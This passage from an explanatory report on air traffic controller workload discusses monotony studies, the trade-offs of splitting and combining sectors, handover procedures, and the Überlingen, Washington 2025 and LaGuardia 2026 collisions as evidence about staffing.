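Error reports can't show whether this happens. According to Schroeder and colleagues, several studies linked errors to problems with perception and vigilance, but the FAA's report form did not collect enough information to examine those problems in depth.

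One possible clue is Rodgers and Nye's finding that when all the aircraft involved were in level flight, 43% of errors were moderately severe, the highest share for any kind of encounter. They suggest that controllers may pay less attention to level aircraft, which are usually the easiest to handle. However, they did not test whether the difference was statistically significant, and they note that level aircraft often fly faster and so lose separation sooner.

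Experiments provide more direct evidence. *Monotony in Air Traffic Control* (Straussberger, 2006), a study for EUROCONTROL, defines monotony as a state of lower physical activation, tiredness, boredom and uneven performance. In the main simulation, 24 controllers each worked two 45-minute runs with either repetitive or varied traffic. Repetitive traffic led to higher scores on a measure that combined heart rate, sleepiness and the feeling of monotony. In the first run, this effect was stronger when traffic was light. Controllers in the monotonous conditions also took longer to resolve an unexpected conflict, but this was only a tendency.

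Straussberger then studied ten controllers at a European centre during 90-minute periods of real work. In repetitive traffic they reported more boredom and less motivation, attentiveness and concentration. Some of these effects were stronger in light traffic. Physiological measures averaged over each period did not show the same effect. Straussberger attributes this to things controllers do to keep themselves active.

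The controllers also reported lower workload in repetitive traffic. A supervisor who looked only at workload ratings could therefore mistake falling concentration for spare capacity. In the foreword, Dirk Schaefer of EUROCONTROL warns that managing more traffic may make it more uniform, so a busy sector could become monotonous too.

Automation could make quiet work more common. In a study by Badea, de Rooij and colleagues (2025), *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control*, 16 students and staff at Delft University of Technology watched software control about eleven aircraft at a time for 67 minutes. Half of them also directed a few fictional flights, which the researchers added to keep them engaged. Most participants reported being very bored, but all 16 detected all seven of the software's faults. The fictional flights reduced boredom, but some participants found them distracting. Five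 of the eight people who had them raised false alarms, compared with one of the eight who did not.

The experiment shows that bored people can still catch every fault for about an hour, at least when they expect faults. The participants knew what kinds of fault to look for, and one occurred roughly every ten minutes. Badea and colleagues concluded that attention had not fallen far enough to affect performance. Someone supervising software that fails once a year would have much less reason to expect a fault, so the result may not apply to them.

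### Which claims about underload hold up

There is reasonable evidence that repetitive traffic makes controllers feel bored and less attentive, because Straussberger found this both in simulation and at work. The evidence that this slows their response to a conflict is much weaker. It is plausible that controllers scan less and relax their standards, but neither the error reports nor these experiments measured this directly.

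Errors may also happen because controllers relax too soon as a busy period ends. Murphy mentions this "post-peak" hypothesis, but the curve groups errors only by the number of aircraft present, so it can't show whether handling eight aircraft is riskier just after a peak than just before one.

The evidence contradicts the claim that an hour of light traffic is more dangerous than an hour of heavy traffic, but a controller with very little to do may still be more likely to miss a particular conflict. On Murphy's curve, controllers with four aircraft make fewer errors per pair than controllers with sixteen, but the difference is only about a third. It should be much larger if spare time were all that mattered. Underload could explain this, but so could mistakes such as missed readbacks, which extra time does little to prevent. Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring how often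 the same controllers miss similar conflicts in quiet, moderate and busy traffic.

Until such evidence exists, a service should not give controllers more aircraft just to keep them alert. On Murphy's curve, two controllers handling four aircraft each would make about 150 errors between them if each worked a million hours. One controller handling all eight would make about 410 in a million hours, so underload would have to be very harmful for one controller to be safer than two.

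## Splitting sectors, combining positions and working in pairs

Sharing traffic between two controllers should reduce errors, but somebody has to divide the traffic, and the controllers have to coordinate. Both tasks take time, so a second controller adds less capacity than the first.

### Who decides to split a sector

The supervisor usually has the final say on opening or merging sectors, according to *The ATC Shift Supervisor*, an article on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference. SKYbrary's *ATM Sector Management* lists typical reasons for opening a sector, such as forecast traffic above 90% of capacity, more than 20 aircraft expected on the frequency at once, thunderstorms, or many flights to and from nearby airports. Each unit sets its own criteria.

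In Europe, supervisors generally decide how to divide the airspace into sectors using entry and occupancy counts, which don't show how flights will interact. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Human-machine collaboration in en-route operations* (2025) describes a tool that scores each sector's complexity from 1 to 5 for the next 20, 40 and 60 minutes. The number of aircraft and the number of potential conflicts each have a weight of 40%. The other 20% is for flights that should need little attention, which lower the score. A supervisor can compare the scores for several ways of dividing the airspace. The weights come from controllers' opinions, so the score's accuracy depends on how well they judge what makes traffic hard.

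### How the new controller takes over

The new controller checks the equipment, tells neighbouring sectors that the position is opening, and gets a briefing from the controller who has been handling the traffic. The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) sets out four stages for handing over a position:

1. The incoming controller reads the status displays, listens to the radio and studies the traffic.
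2. The outgoing controller explains anything unusual, describes the traffic and answers questions.
3. The incoming controller states that they have taken responsibility.
4. The outgoing controller stays to check for omissions and see whether the newcomer needs help.

Both controllers are equally responsible for ensuring that the briefing is complete. A later rule, in the FAA's *Explanation of Changes*, requires them to keep the checklist displayed throughout the briefing. One checklist in SKYbrary's *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses* includes current conflicts and their planned solutions, weather, faulty equipment and direct routes already given to crews. The planned solutions matter because the radar screen may not show that a controller intends to stop a climbing aircraft at 33,000 feet.

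The FAA asks for extra care when controllers combine or separate positions. The fourth stage is harder in a split because the outgoing controller is still handling half of the traffic and can't simply watch the newcomer.

Crews in the new sector also have to change frequency. According to SKYbrary's *Transfer of Communication*, the controller instructs them to do so by voice or datalink. Too many changes in a short time can block the frequency or leave a crew on the wrong one, so SKYbrary advises controllers to space the changes out.

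### Why a late split adds work

SKYbrary recommends opening a sector 10 to 20 minutes before the traffic builds up. Splitting a sector initially adds work for the existing controller. In a hypothetical split with a three-minute briefing and eight aircraft changing frequency, at 14 seconds each (the FAA model's time for a handoff), the extra work would total 292 seconds.

A controller who is busy half the time has 30 spare seconds in every minute and can finish this work in about 10 minutes. A controller who is busy 70% of the time needs 16 minutes, and one who is busy 90% of the time needs 49, by which time the peak may be over. In practice, a controller that busy would probably shorten the briefing or neglect some of the traffic. The newcomer would then take over a heavy load without knowing the situation, and might discover a conflict too late.

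If a unit splits a sector early and traffic turns out lighter than forecast, it has used a controller it didn't need, and SKYbrary warns that staff may then work three or four hours without a break.

### How much capacity a split adds

In the invented example from the earlier capacity calculation, one controller needs 60N + 0.9N² seconds to handle N flights an hour, and reaches the 42-minute limit at 29 flights. If the supervisor splits the sector in two and every flight crosses both halves, each controller spends 55 seconds on each flight, including coordination with the other, and has half as many conflicts to resolve as before. Each controller's work is therefore 55N + 0.45N² seconds.

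At 35 flights this comes to 1,925 + 551 = 2,476 seconds, just within the limit of 2,520. Doubling the number of controllers raises capacity by only 21%, because both must handle every flight. The table extends the example to a second round of splitting and a split in which each flight stays in one half and the controllers need no extra coordination.

| Arrangement | Work for each controller (seconds) | Flights per hour | Flights per controller |
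|---|---|---|---|
| One sector | 60N + 0.9N² | 29 | 29 |
| Two sectors, every flight crosses both | 55N + 0.45N² | 35 | 17.5 |
| Four sectors, every flight crosses all four | 55N + 0.225N² | 39 | 9.75 |
| Two sectors, each flight stays in one | 30N + 0.45N² | 48 | 24 |

If every flight crosses every sector, capacity cannot exceed 45 flights an hour, because 55 seconds of routine work on each flight would fill the 42 minutes even without conflicts. According to SKYbrary, a sector becomes inefficient if aircraft cross it in less than about five minutes, which sets a rough practical limit on how small sectors can be.

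The last row shows that where the boundary goes can matter more than the number of sectors. Dividing a sector by altitude works well for cruising traffic, since most flights stay on one side, but climbing and descending flights cross the boundary. Oman told ICAO that it was dividing Muscat's Central Sector into upper and lower parts mainly because the radio frequency was too busy. That change is permanent, but supervisors also choose how to divide airspace during a shift. For instance, they may replace one upper and two lower sectors with three stacked by altitude when overflights start to outnumber arrivals and departures.

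### Putting sectors back together

When traffic falls, the extra coordination is no longer worthwhile. At 20 flights an hour, the two controllers in the first split would do 43 minutes of work between them, while one controller handling the whole sector would do 26.

SKYbrary advises merging sectors once most conflicts are resolved, and only if they are unlikely to need splitting again for at least 30 to 40 minutes. Controllers usually keep monitoring the closed sector's frequency, often for half an hour or more, in case a crew calls on it. The main danger is underestimating the traffic, which would overload the remaining controller soon after the merger. Towers combine positions for similar reasons, as those at Washington National and LaGuardia had done before the collisions there in 2025 and 2026.

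### What the second member of a team checks

A supervisor can also add a data controller instead of splitting the sector. This avoids frequency changes and an extra boundary, but only one person can talk on the frequency at a time, so it relieves a congested radio less than splitting does.

Besides planning and coordinating, the data controller checks the radar controller's work. Under FAA rules, the data controller listens to the radio when nothing more urgent needs doing, compares the flight data with the radar picture, and records instructions heard on the frequency. A data controller who accepts a handoff must tell the radar controller immediately; otherwise, the two might plan for different traffic.

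Suppose each of two controllers misses 1 conflict in 100. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss only 1 in 10,000. But they look at the same data and may share a wrong assumption. If a tenth of each controller's misses have a cause that also misleads the other, the pair misses about 1 in 900. The second controller still helps a great deal, but far less than if their mistakes were independent.

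Error rates in real operations are hard to compare between single controllers and pairs, because supervisors tend to have one controller work alone in light traffic and add a second when it gets busy. Pairs could therefore have more errors per hour even if the second person prevents many. A fair comparison would need similar traffic with one controller and with two. The case for pairs therefore depends largely on individual accidents and on the reasoning that a second person can catch the first one's errors.

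### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two planes. The Zurich centre was controlling both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes how one controller came to be doing several jobs with degraded equipment.

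At about 21:15 UTC, one of the two controllers on the night shift went to rest in a lounge beyond calling distance. This was against the official roster, but controllers had done it for years and managers tolerated it. The other controller had to do the radar and planning work and some of the supervisor's duties. An assistant stayed in the room but was not qualified to control traffic.

Technicians were changing the sector layout that night, which put the radar into a backup mode that did not automatically match new aircraft to their flight plans or give a visual warning of conflicts. The controller did not know the visual warning was off. The main telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also down, and the backup telephone system had a fault.

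A delayed Airbus then needed guidance into Friedrichshafen, which neither controller had expected when the second one left. The approach required a different frequency at a second workstation, so the remaining controller had to move between two positions with radar screens set to different scales. Repeated attempts to telephone Friedrichshafen took more time.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:29:50 | The Boeing levels off at 36,000 feet |
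| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew calls Zurich at the same altitude, 64 nautical miles from the Boeing |
| 21:33:24 | Software at the Karlsruhe centre warns of the conflict. Staff there try to call Zurich 11 times |
| 21:33:49 | Last moment at which a normal descent would have kept the aircraft separated |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The on-board collision avoidance systems tell the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
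| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended. The controller saw the Tupolev start descending, thought the problem was solved and went back to the Airbus. The Airbus's crew was calling him at the same time as the Boeing's crew.

Besides staffing, BFU blamed the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the advice of the collision avoidance system, and unclear, partly contradictory international rules on using such systems. But it concluded that at least one more controller should have been working. The planning controller's duties at Zurich included warning the radar controller when separation at a crossing point was no longer assured. A planner would have had more than three and a half minutes after the Tupolev's first call to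 notice the conflict, but would have had to compare the flight strips with the radar, because the strips did not show it.

A traffic limit would probably not have helped, because traffic was light. According to the BFU, the controller could easily have resolved the conflict alone if it had been noticed earlier. The number of aircraft mattered less than the attention the controller had to give the Airbus at another workstation.

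In May 2001, the same controller, also working alone, recognised a conflict but misjudged the distance needed, and the aircraft lost separation. BFU saw the same weakness in both events, because nobody was there to catch the mistake. Two events can't show how much riskier it is to work alone, because Zurich's controllers had often done so at night.

The FAA now requires managers of combined tower and radar facilities to assign at least two fully certified people to midnight shifts, if they are available. When traffic permits, one of them can still take over all functions while the other has a meal or a break. If a controller working an area alone between midnight and 5 a.m. does not respond to a neighbouring facility, staff there must find out immediately what is wrong.

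### Assigning flights instead of airspace

Flight-centric control avoids some of the drawbacks of splitting sectors by removing the sectors. Each controller keeps the same flights across a large area, while colleagues handle other flights there. *Design & Validation of a Flight Centric Workload Model* (Finck, Névir and Kluenker) describes a version in which one controller replaces the radar and planning pair. Software hides irrelevant traffic, checks for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and assigns each one to a controller to resolve. The controller can test a solution before using it.

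The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center and Dresden's technical university, simulated Hungarian airspace above 32,500 feet. They first used 30 runs to measure how long tasks took and to fit a workload formula to controllers' ratings. In another 30 runs, five controllers worked at once, and the researchers compared allocating flights at random with giving each new flight to the controller with the lowest calculated workload.

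In the first set of runs, a crew's first call took an average of 13.3 seconds and its last call 11.3. A flight crossing three ordinary sectors would therefore need about 74 seconds of first and last calls, compared with 25 under one flight-centric controller. The saving in total work is probably smaller, because the formula leaves out coordination. In a sector, one controller usually handles both aircraft in a conflict, but if flights were divided randomly and evenly among five controllers, about four conflicts in five would involve aircraft handled by different controllers.

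Finck and colleagues consider conflict detection software necessary because each controller has a larger area to monitor. Losing the software, as Zurich lost its visual warning, would be more serious than in a small sector. There would also be no planning controller to notice what the software missed.

### Matching controllers to sectors

A supervisor can split a sector only if another qualified controller is available. Controllers in upper airspace centres normally need a separate qualification, called an endorsement, for the sectors they work, so a controller may be free but not allowed to help split the overloaded sector.

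Hagl, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *Competent, Not Necessarily Confident*, tested a tool at the Maastricht centre that could allow this rule to be relaxed. The tool uses radar recordings and training records to score each controller's experience with, for example, complex sectors and military activity. It also predicts the score a sector will require at a given time, and labels the controller "able" or "not able" to work it.

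Seventeen controllers each completed five simulations of about 40 minutes, two in sectors they were endorsed to work and three in sectors they were not. The scenarios included bad weather, military activity and emergencies.

| Average rating | Endorsed | Not endorsed, "able" | Not endorsed, "not able" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to engage mental resources strongly (1–6) | 2.79 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Situation awareness (0–6) | 5.54 | 4.39 | 4.08 |
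| Worked safely (1–6) | 5.68 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| Worked expeditiously (1–6) | 5.50 | 4.25 | 4.00 |

Controllers were clearly less comfortable in unfamiliar sectors, but heart-rate measurements showed no significant increase in stress. None of the ratings differed significantly between "able" and "not able" sectors, so the experiment gives little reason to trust the tool's labels. Hagl and colleagues suggest that the tool may have been too cautious, and note that they had not yet calibrated it.

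They also report that average ratings stayed within acceptable limits, which they define as the favourable side of each scale. The effort rating of 4.06 for "not able" sectors seems to fall outside those limits, because it is above the midpoint of 3.5.

There were no safety events attributable to the controllers, but the 51 runs in unfamiliar sectors total only about 34 hours. On the FAA error curve described earlier, a controller handling eight aircraft makes roughly one error every 2,400 hours. Even if errors were ten times as common in unfamiliar sectors, 34 hours would most likely pass without one.

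Thirteen of the controllers estimated the chance that the new system would make their jobs less satisfying, and the average answer was 46%. Some worried about unexpected situations in sectors they did not know well. One feared that working more sectors would leave too little time in each to stay proficient, a risk that short simulations can't test.

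## Combined positions in the 2025 Washington and 2026 LaGuardia collisions

A second controller can help only if someone decides to use one. On the night of 29 January 2025, the tower at Washington National Airport had enough controllers on duty to handle planes and helicopters separately, but one controller was doing both jobs. At 20:48, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency, published its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*, in 2026.

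Besides the local controller, Washington's tower has a helicopter controller, who clears helicopters along charted routes and keeps them away from airliners. An assistant local controller watches the traffic and points out conflicts. On the day of the collision, the tower combined the local and helicopter positions at 15:40. The controller who was working both when the aircraft collided had taken over at 19:28.

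### The last 15 minutes at Washington

A busy period had begun at about 20:00. The table shows how many aircraft the controller was handling, including planes on the ground.

| Time before the collision | Planes | Helicopters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 13 minutes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 minutes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3½ minutes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 90 seconds | 7 | 5 | 12 |

The controller told investigators he was starting to feel "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he had about ten aircraft. He thought about asking for a separate helicopter controller, but then a helicopter left the airspace and the work seemed manageable again. He said he would have asked if he had received two more helicopters. After the lull, the number of helicopters rose by only one, but the number of planes rose from four to seven.

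About five minutes before the collision, the jet's crew called in on their way to runway 1. Other planes were waiting to take off from that runway, but the arrivals were too close together to let them go. The controller asked the crew to circle to runway 33 instead, and they agreed. The approach to runway 33 crosses a helicopter route along the east bank of the river, and the Army helicopter was heading that way.

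Three minutes later, with the two aircraft about 6.5 nautical miles apart, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot replied that the crew had it in sight and asked for visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of another aircraft by watching it. The controller agreed and turned to other traffic.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:46:10 | The controller approves visual separation |
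| 20:46:45 | A medical helicopter calls while the controller is clearing an airliner for immediate takeoff, so the transmissions overlap |
| 20:46:58 | The controller approves an Air Force helicopter's route |
| 20:47:13 | An arriving airliner reports its position, but the medical helicopter's second call partly blocks it |
| 20:47:25 | The controller approves the medical helicopter's route |
| 20:47:33 | The conflict alert starts |
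| 20:47:39 | The controller asks the Army crew whether they have the jet in sight |
| 20:47:42 | He tells them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter presses a microphone switch and blocks the words |
| 20:47:54 | The arriving airliner calls for the third time |
| 20:47:59 | The aircraft collide |

The controller spent 49% of the last 18 minutes, and 60% of the last two, talking or listening on the radio. The second figure is above the 50% level that the National Research Council links to disturbed awareness.

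The controller had meant to tell the jet's crew about the helicopter but never did. He expected the jet to land before the helicopter reached its path. When he saw the two converging, he asked the helicopter crew a question instead of issuing a safety alert, which would have given the other aircraft's position and an instruction to turn, climb or descend immediately. The NTSB concluded that a standard alert to either crew could have prevented the collision. It also noted that asking the question took less mental effort. Sperandio had described controllers switching to easier methods as traffic rises, but here the easier method left out the information the crew needed.

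There was very little time to act by then. The NTSB cites a 2021 study by Crutchfield and colleagues in which expert tower controllers' average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. The conflict alert started 26 seconds before the collision. A controller who took 14 seconds to notice a problem that began at that moment would have had 12 seconds left to warn the crews, who would have needed some of that time to manoeuvre. A delay of 204 seconds is longer than the time from the first traffic advisory to the collision.

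### Why one controller had both jobs

The tower's procedures normally called for a separate helicopter position from 10:00 to 21:30 on weekdays. The accident happened on a Wednesday, within those hours. However, a supervisor could combine the positions after considering listed factors such as weather, staffing and the amount of airline and helicopter traffic. The procedures gave no method for weighing these factors. The tower had staffed the positions separately for only about 1 hour and 20 minutes that day.

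The supervisor on duty had not made the original decision to combine the positions, but he considered the arrangement standard and saw no reason to change it. Three certified controllers and one trainee were on break outside the tower cab, and the NTSB concluded that a staff shortage was not the reason for combining the positions.

Investigators could not establish why the positions were combined, because the tower no longer required supervisors to record the reason. In June 2023 it had stopped requiring them to log when they combined the positions, and in June 2024 it had stopped requiring them to log why. The NTSB found that this made supervisors less likely to think about the risks. But a logging rule is not enough by itself. While the tower still had one, outside inspectors found cases where staff had combined or separated the positions without making the required entry.

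Some controllers preferred the combined position. One told investigators that when helicopter traffic was light, combining the positions saved back-and-forth with a second controller and helped build a bigger picture of the traffic. Another agreed that it reduced coordination, but valued the extra pair of eyes, quieter frequency and help with sudden surges that separate positions provided. A third said that doing both jobs meant constantly dividing attention between helicopters and planes.

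The argument about coordination is reasonable, especially because this collision was between a plane and a helicopter. With separate positions, each aircraft would have had a different controller, and the local controller would have had to tell the helicopter controller about the change of runway. However, the helicopter controller would have had five aircraft to watch instead of twelve, and preventing this kind of conflict would have been that controller's main task. The NTSB concluded that the tower should have separated the positions, but said only that the helicopter crew "might" then have received a better and earlier warning.

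### The colleagues who could have stepped in

The assistant local controller was writing down what the helicopters were doing as the two aircraft converged. The NTSB concluded that she should have been watching the traffic and left the notes until later. She normally worked as a traffic management coordinator and was at the position to keep her qualification current. In the previous month she had worked less than two hours as assistant and none as helicopter controller. She was responsible for checking the local controller's work, and combining the positions gave her more to do because she had to monitor both frequencies and all twelve aircraft.

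After the accident, investigators asked all three people to rate the traffic from 1 to 5.

| | Volume | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Local controller | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Assistant local controller | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| Supervisor | 3 | 2 |

The ratings may reflect hindsight, but the supervisor's memory of the traffic also differs from the recordings. He recalled the tower working one helicopter at a time in the hour before the collision. In the last 20 minutes, the controller was handling three to five in every count the investigators reported.

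The supervisor had worked various positions since 16:30 with only a few minutes between them, and had been supervising since 18:23. Under an agreement between the FAA and the controllers' union, controllers should not work more than two hours without a break, but the agreement does not cover supervisors. The NTSB concluded that long hours on position and complacency had probably made him less alert. It cites a 1989 simulation by Thackray and Touchstone in which people who had spent more than 90 minutes on the task took longer to notice two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path.

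This explanation is plausible, but nobody measured the supervisor's alertness that night. His belief that combined positions were normal could also explain why he left them combined, and a well-rested supervisor with the same belief might have done the same. A rule on breaks would address only one of these possible causes.

### An alert that was usually unnecessary

Controllers at Washington heard conflict alerts often. In the half hour before the accident, alerts were audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions, although some of these were the same alert continuing. Radar replays show five separate alerts in the final 18 minutes. Controllers said the alerts often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths or continued after they had dealt with the problem.

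A 2007 study by Allendoerfer and colleagues, which the NTSB cites, examined 607 alerts at 22 US facilities. Controllers did not respond to 44% of the alerts at terminal facilities, and no operational errors or deviations followed in those cases. When controllers did act, they had usually started before the alert. The NTSB gives an estimate that 81–87% of alerts are a nuisance. People who get frequent unnecessary alerts can learn to respond slowly or not at all, an effect known as alert desensitisation.

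It is unclear how much desensitisation contributed to this accident. The controller responded about six seconds after the alert began, and he spent part of that time finishing an exchange with another helicopter. The supervisor did not remember hearing the alert. A clearer problem is that the alert looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was, so the controller had to judge the danger himself when he had little attention to spare.

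### Separate frequencies and separation by eye

Although one controller was handling all the traffic, helicopters and planes stayed on separate radio frequencies. The helicopter and jet crews could both hear the controller but not each other. On a shared frequency, the helicopter crew would have heard the jet's crew accept the circling approach and read back their landing clearance, and the jet's crew would have heard the helicopter report its position.

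Separate frequencies spare crews from irrelevant calls, reduce congestion and make it easier to split the positions again. Moving everyone to one frequency would also make crews more likely to talk over each other, which was already a problem that night. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study the benefits and risks of a shared frequency when the positions are combined, rather than require one.

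The helicopter crew had also missed the word "circling" in the controller's first message because of poor reception, and they never received the later instruction to pass behind the jet. When the instructor pilot first reported the jet in sight, it was one of five approaching planes, all distant points of light. The NTSB concluded that he had probably identified the wrong one. Only 5–7% of arrivals from the south had landed on runway 33 in the previous year, so he had good reason to expect the jet to continue towards runway 1.

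Visual separation has no minimum distance. Without it, the controller would have had to keep the two aircraft at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. A former operations manager said that the tower relied on pilots to provide separation 99% of the time. An Army instructor admitted that he had sometimes reported traffic in sight before he could see it. He did this because he might otherwise have had to hold and he knew the traffic was no threat.

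Visual separation had made the combined position more practical by leaving pilots to keep their aircraft apart, which reduced the controller's work. To apply the standard distances, the controller would have had to hold helicopters more often and sometimes tell airliners to abandon their landings. But the pilots were poorly placed to keep their aircraft apart at night, and the jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before the collision.

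### Too many arrivals

Some of the controller's workload came from decisions made long before that night. The airport's arrival rate was 36 an hour when planes landed on runway 1 in good weather. In 2023, the radar facility that feeds traffic to the tower asked to reduce the rate to 32. The tower's operations manager told investigators that district management had called the request "too political".

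The tower and the radar facility had agreed that arrivals would be 4 miles apart when the tower needed room for departures. An FAA review after the accident found that arrivals were closer than that about 40% of the time. Airlines made the problem worse by scheduling flights close together within their allotted periods. Controllers often created gaps by sending planes to runway 33, as the controller did with the PSA jet. At least ten years earlier, the FAA had installed software at the radar facility to space arrivals by time, but the facility had never used it.

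A change in how the FAA counted traffic had also made the tower look less busy. According to a 2018 appeal by the tower's manager, the agency stopped crediting the tower with certain aircraft that the radar facility had also handled. The tower's helicopter count fell by 70%, but the actual number of helicopters did not change. The FAA downgraded the tower that year, which lowered its pay level, and staff said experienced controllers then left. The NTSB could not link the downgrade directly to the accident.

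### What caused the Washington collision

The NTSB did not treat controller workload as the main cause. Its statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, flying over the eastern shoreline, would pass only about 75 feet below a plane approaching runway 33. The statement then lists the FAA's failures to review the route and act on warnings, and its overreliance on visual separation.

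The helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet and the tower team's loss of situation awareness were also causes. The NTSB attributes the tower team's loss of awareness to the workload of the combined positions and the lack of a process for assessing risk during a shift. The Army's failure to make sure pilots understood the errors in their altimeters was another cause. The crew probably believed they were about 100 feet lower than they were, and the aircraft collided at 278 feet.

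The contributing factors include the high arrival rate, the limits of the collision warning systems on both aircraft, and poor sharing of safety data. With a safer helicopter route, the same overloaded controller might have finished the shift without incident. The accident is therefore good evidence that combining positions can remove a safeguard, but weak evidence of how often it leads to accidents.

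### The recommendations and the FAA's response

Three of the 33 new recommendations to the FAA deal directly with the decision to keep the positions combined. The NTSB asked the agency to:

- limit how long supervisors can work without relief
- give supervisors a tool for assessing risk during a shift
- require every tower to log when and why it combines another position with local control, or has a supervisor also work a control position

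It also recommended conflict alerts that vary with the severity of the danger, a limit on flights per half hour at Washington, and annual training in recognising threats and errors. The FAA does not have to accept any of these recommendations.

By January 2026, the FAA had made more progress on the helicopter route and arrival traffic than on supervision. It cut the arrival rate to 30 an hour in February 2025. In March 2025, it removed the section of the helicopter route near runway 33 from its charts and stopped using that runway during certain helicopter operations. The radar facility began limited use of the arrival spacing software in October 2025, and the FAA expected full use by March 2026.

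The FAA's August 2025 rule discourages giving supervisors other duties. It would not have changed the arrangement at Washington, because the supervisor was not working another position when the aircraft collided. Low staffing may also make regular breaks harder to provide. The tower had four supervisors available to work shifts at the time of the accident but only three in January 2026, although the FAA had authorised eight. The number of available certified controllers had fallen from 25 to 20.

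### One controller on two frequencies at LaGuardia

On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet from Montreal hit an airport fire truck while landing on runway 4 at New York's LaGuardia Airport. Both pilots died, and 39 other people were injured. The NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026), updated on 23 April, describes its findings as preliminary and subject to change.

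According to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*, one controller was handling both the ground and local frequencies because of another emergency. Newsday (2026) adds that traffic was unusually heavy. At 23:35:07, the controller cleared the jet to land. KTVZ reports that a convoy of fire trucks left its station 21 seconds later to respond to the other emergency. The controller then cleared one of the trucks to cross runway 4 while the jet was on its final approach.

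The controller realised the danger and called for the truck to stop. One of the firefighters heard the first call but did not know whom it was for. PBS reports that he understood only when the controller said "Truck 1, stop, stop, stop", and by then the truck was on the runway. The collision happened at 23:37, about two minutes after the landing clearance.

Two automatic safeguards also failed to prevent the collision. The tower's warning system gave no alert, and Newsday reports that the truck's lack of a transponder hampered it. Red stop lights for crossing traffic at the runway entrance were on until about three seconds before the collision, but the truck drove through them. The lights are designed to go out two or three seconds before a plane reaches the crossing.

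These preliminary facts do not establish that combining the positions caused the collision, since a controller working only the local position could also forget a landing clearance. However, when two people work the positions, the ground controller normally has to ask the local controller before sending a vehicle across an active runway. Some Washington controllers were glad to avoid this kind of coordination, but it gives the local controller a chance to remember the arriving plane.

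### The controllers who left early

In August 2026, a dispute arose over how many people were in the LaGuardia tower on the night of the March collision. ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026) cites sources who said the FAA wanted to dismiss two controllers for going home early that night. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Moves To Fire LaGuardia Controllers*, writes that they reportedly left about an hour early. A government source confirmed the early departures to CBS News (*LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work early before deadly collision*). According to CP24's *U.S. flight controllers allegedly punched out early before Air Canada plane crash* (2026), the controllers' union acknowledged the allegations, though not necessarily that they were true.

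These reports are separate from the April findings on the collision. Even if both controllers left early, their absence contributed to the accident only if one of them would otherwise have taken over a position or helped in some other way. Dismissing them would also not establish whether leaving early was common at the tower, or whether managers knew about it. Managers at Zurich had tolerated a similar practice before the Überlingen collision.

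At Washington, the supervisor said nobody had gone home early. The extra controllers were in the building but on break, and nobody called them back. A roster can therefore overstate the help available, either because people have left or because nobody asks them to step in.

### When a limit depends on someone noticing

The decision to split Washington's combined position depended on the controller asking for help or the supervisor seeing that he needed it, not on a traffic figure like the Monitor Alert Parameter. The controller noticed that he was under strain, but he took one helicopter's departure as a sign that the pressure was easing. The count fell to eight aircraft, then rose to twelve in less than six minutes.

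Asking for help was also harder than it should have been. The NTSB found nothing in the tower's procedures or training documents about how or when a controller should ask for relief. The operations manager described a habit of making the traffic work whatever the pressure. That habit may lead a controller to see asking for help as an admission of failure, and a supervisor may assume that a controller who doesn't ask is coping.

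A fixed aircraft limit would have avoided some of these problems. If the tower had required separate positions at ten aircraft, the count would have triggered a split about 13 minutes before the collision. That might have been enough time to call someone back from a break and complete a handover. A trigger at twelve would have left only 90 seconds. But the choice of ten relies on hindsight, and if the tower often handles ten aircraft safely, supervisors might come to treat the trigger as another nuisance alarm.

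The tower already had a simpler protection, a rule that the positions should normally be separate until 21:30. The rule did not depend on anyone recognising an overload, but supervisors could override it too easily. If they had been allowed to combine the positions only for a short period, and had to renew the decision each time, someone would have had to look at the traffic again that evening.

An emergency like the one at LaGuardia can add a great deal of work within a minute or two, and neither a traffic trigger nor a renewed decision would give much warning of it. A tower can handle this only if a qualified controller is already in the cab and free to help.

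## Standard phrases, procedures and text messages between controller and pilot

Standard phrases are meant to prevent confusion like that at LaGuardia, where a firefighter heard the controller's first call to stop but did not know whom it was for. They also keep each exchange short, so one controller can talk to many aircraft on one frequency.

*The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) analysed 51 hours of radio recordings from five US en route centres. On average, an aircraft and its controller exchanged about 10 messages, using 28 seconds of airtime, before the crew moved to the next frequency. For 30 flights an hour, that is about 14 minutes of talking, and one extra second on every message would add another 5 minutes. The length of an exchange is also part of Brazil's capacity formula, described earlier. In that example, cutting each exchange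 from 9 seconds to 8 would raise the limit from eight aircraft to nine.

### One exchange, part by part

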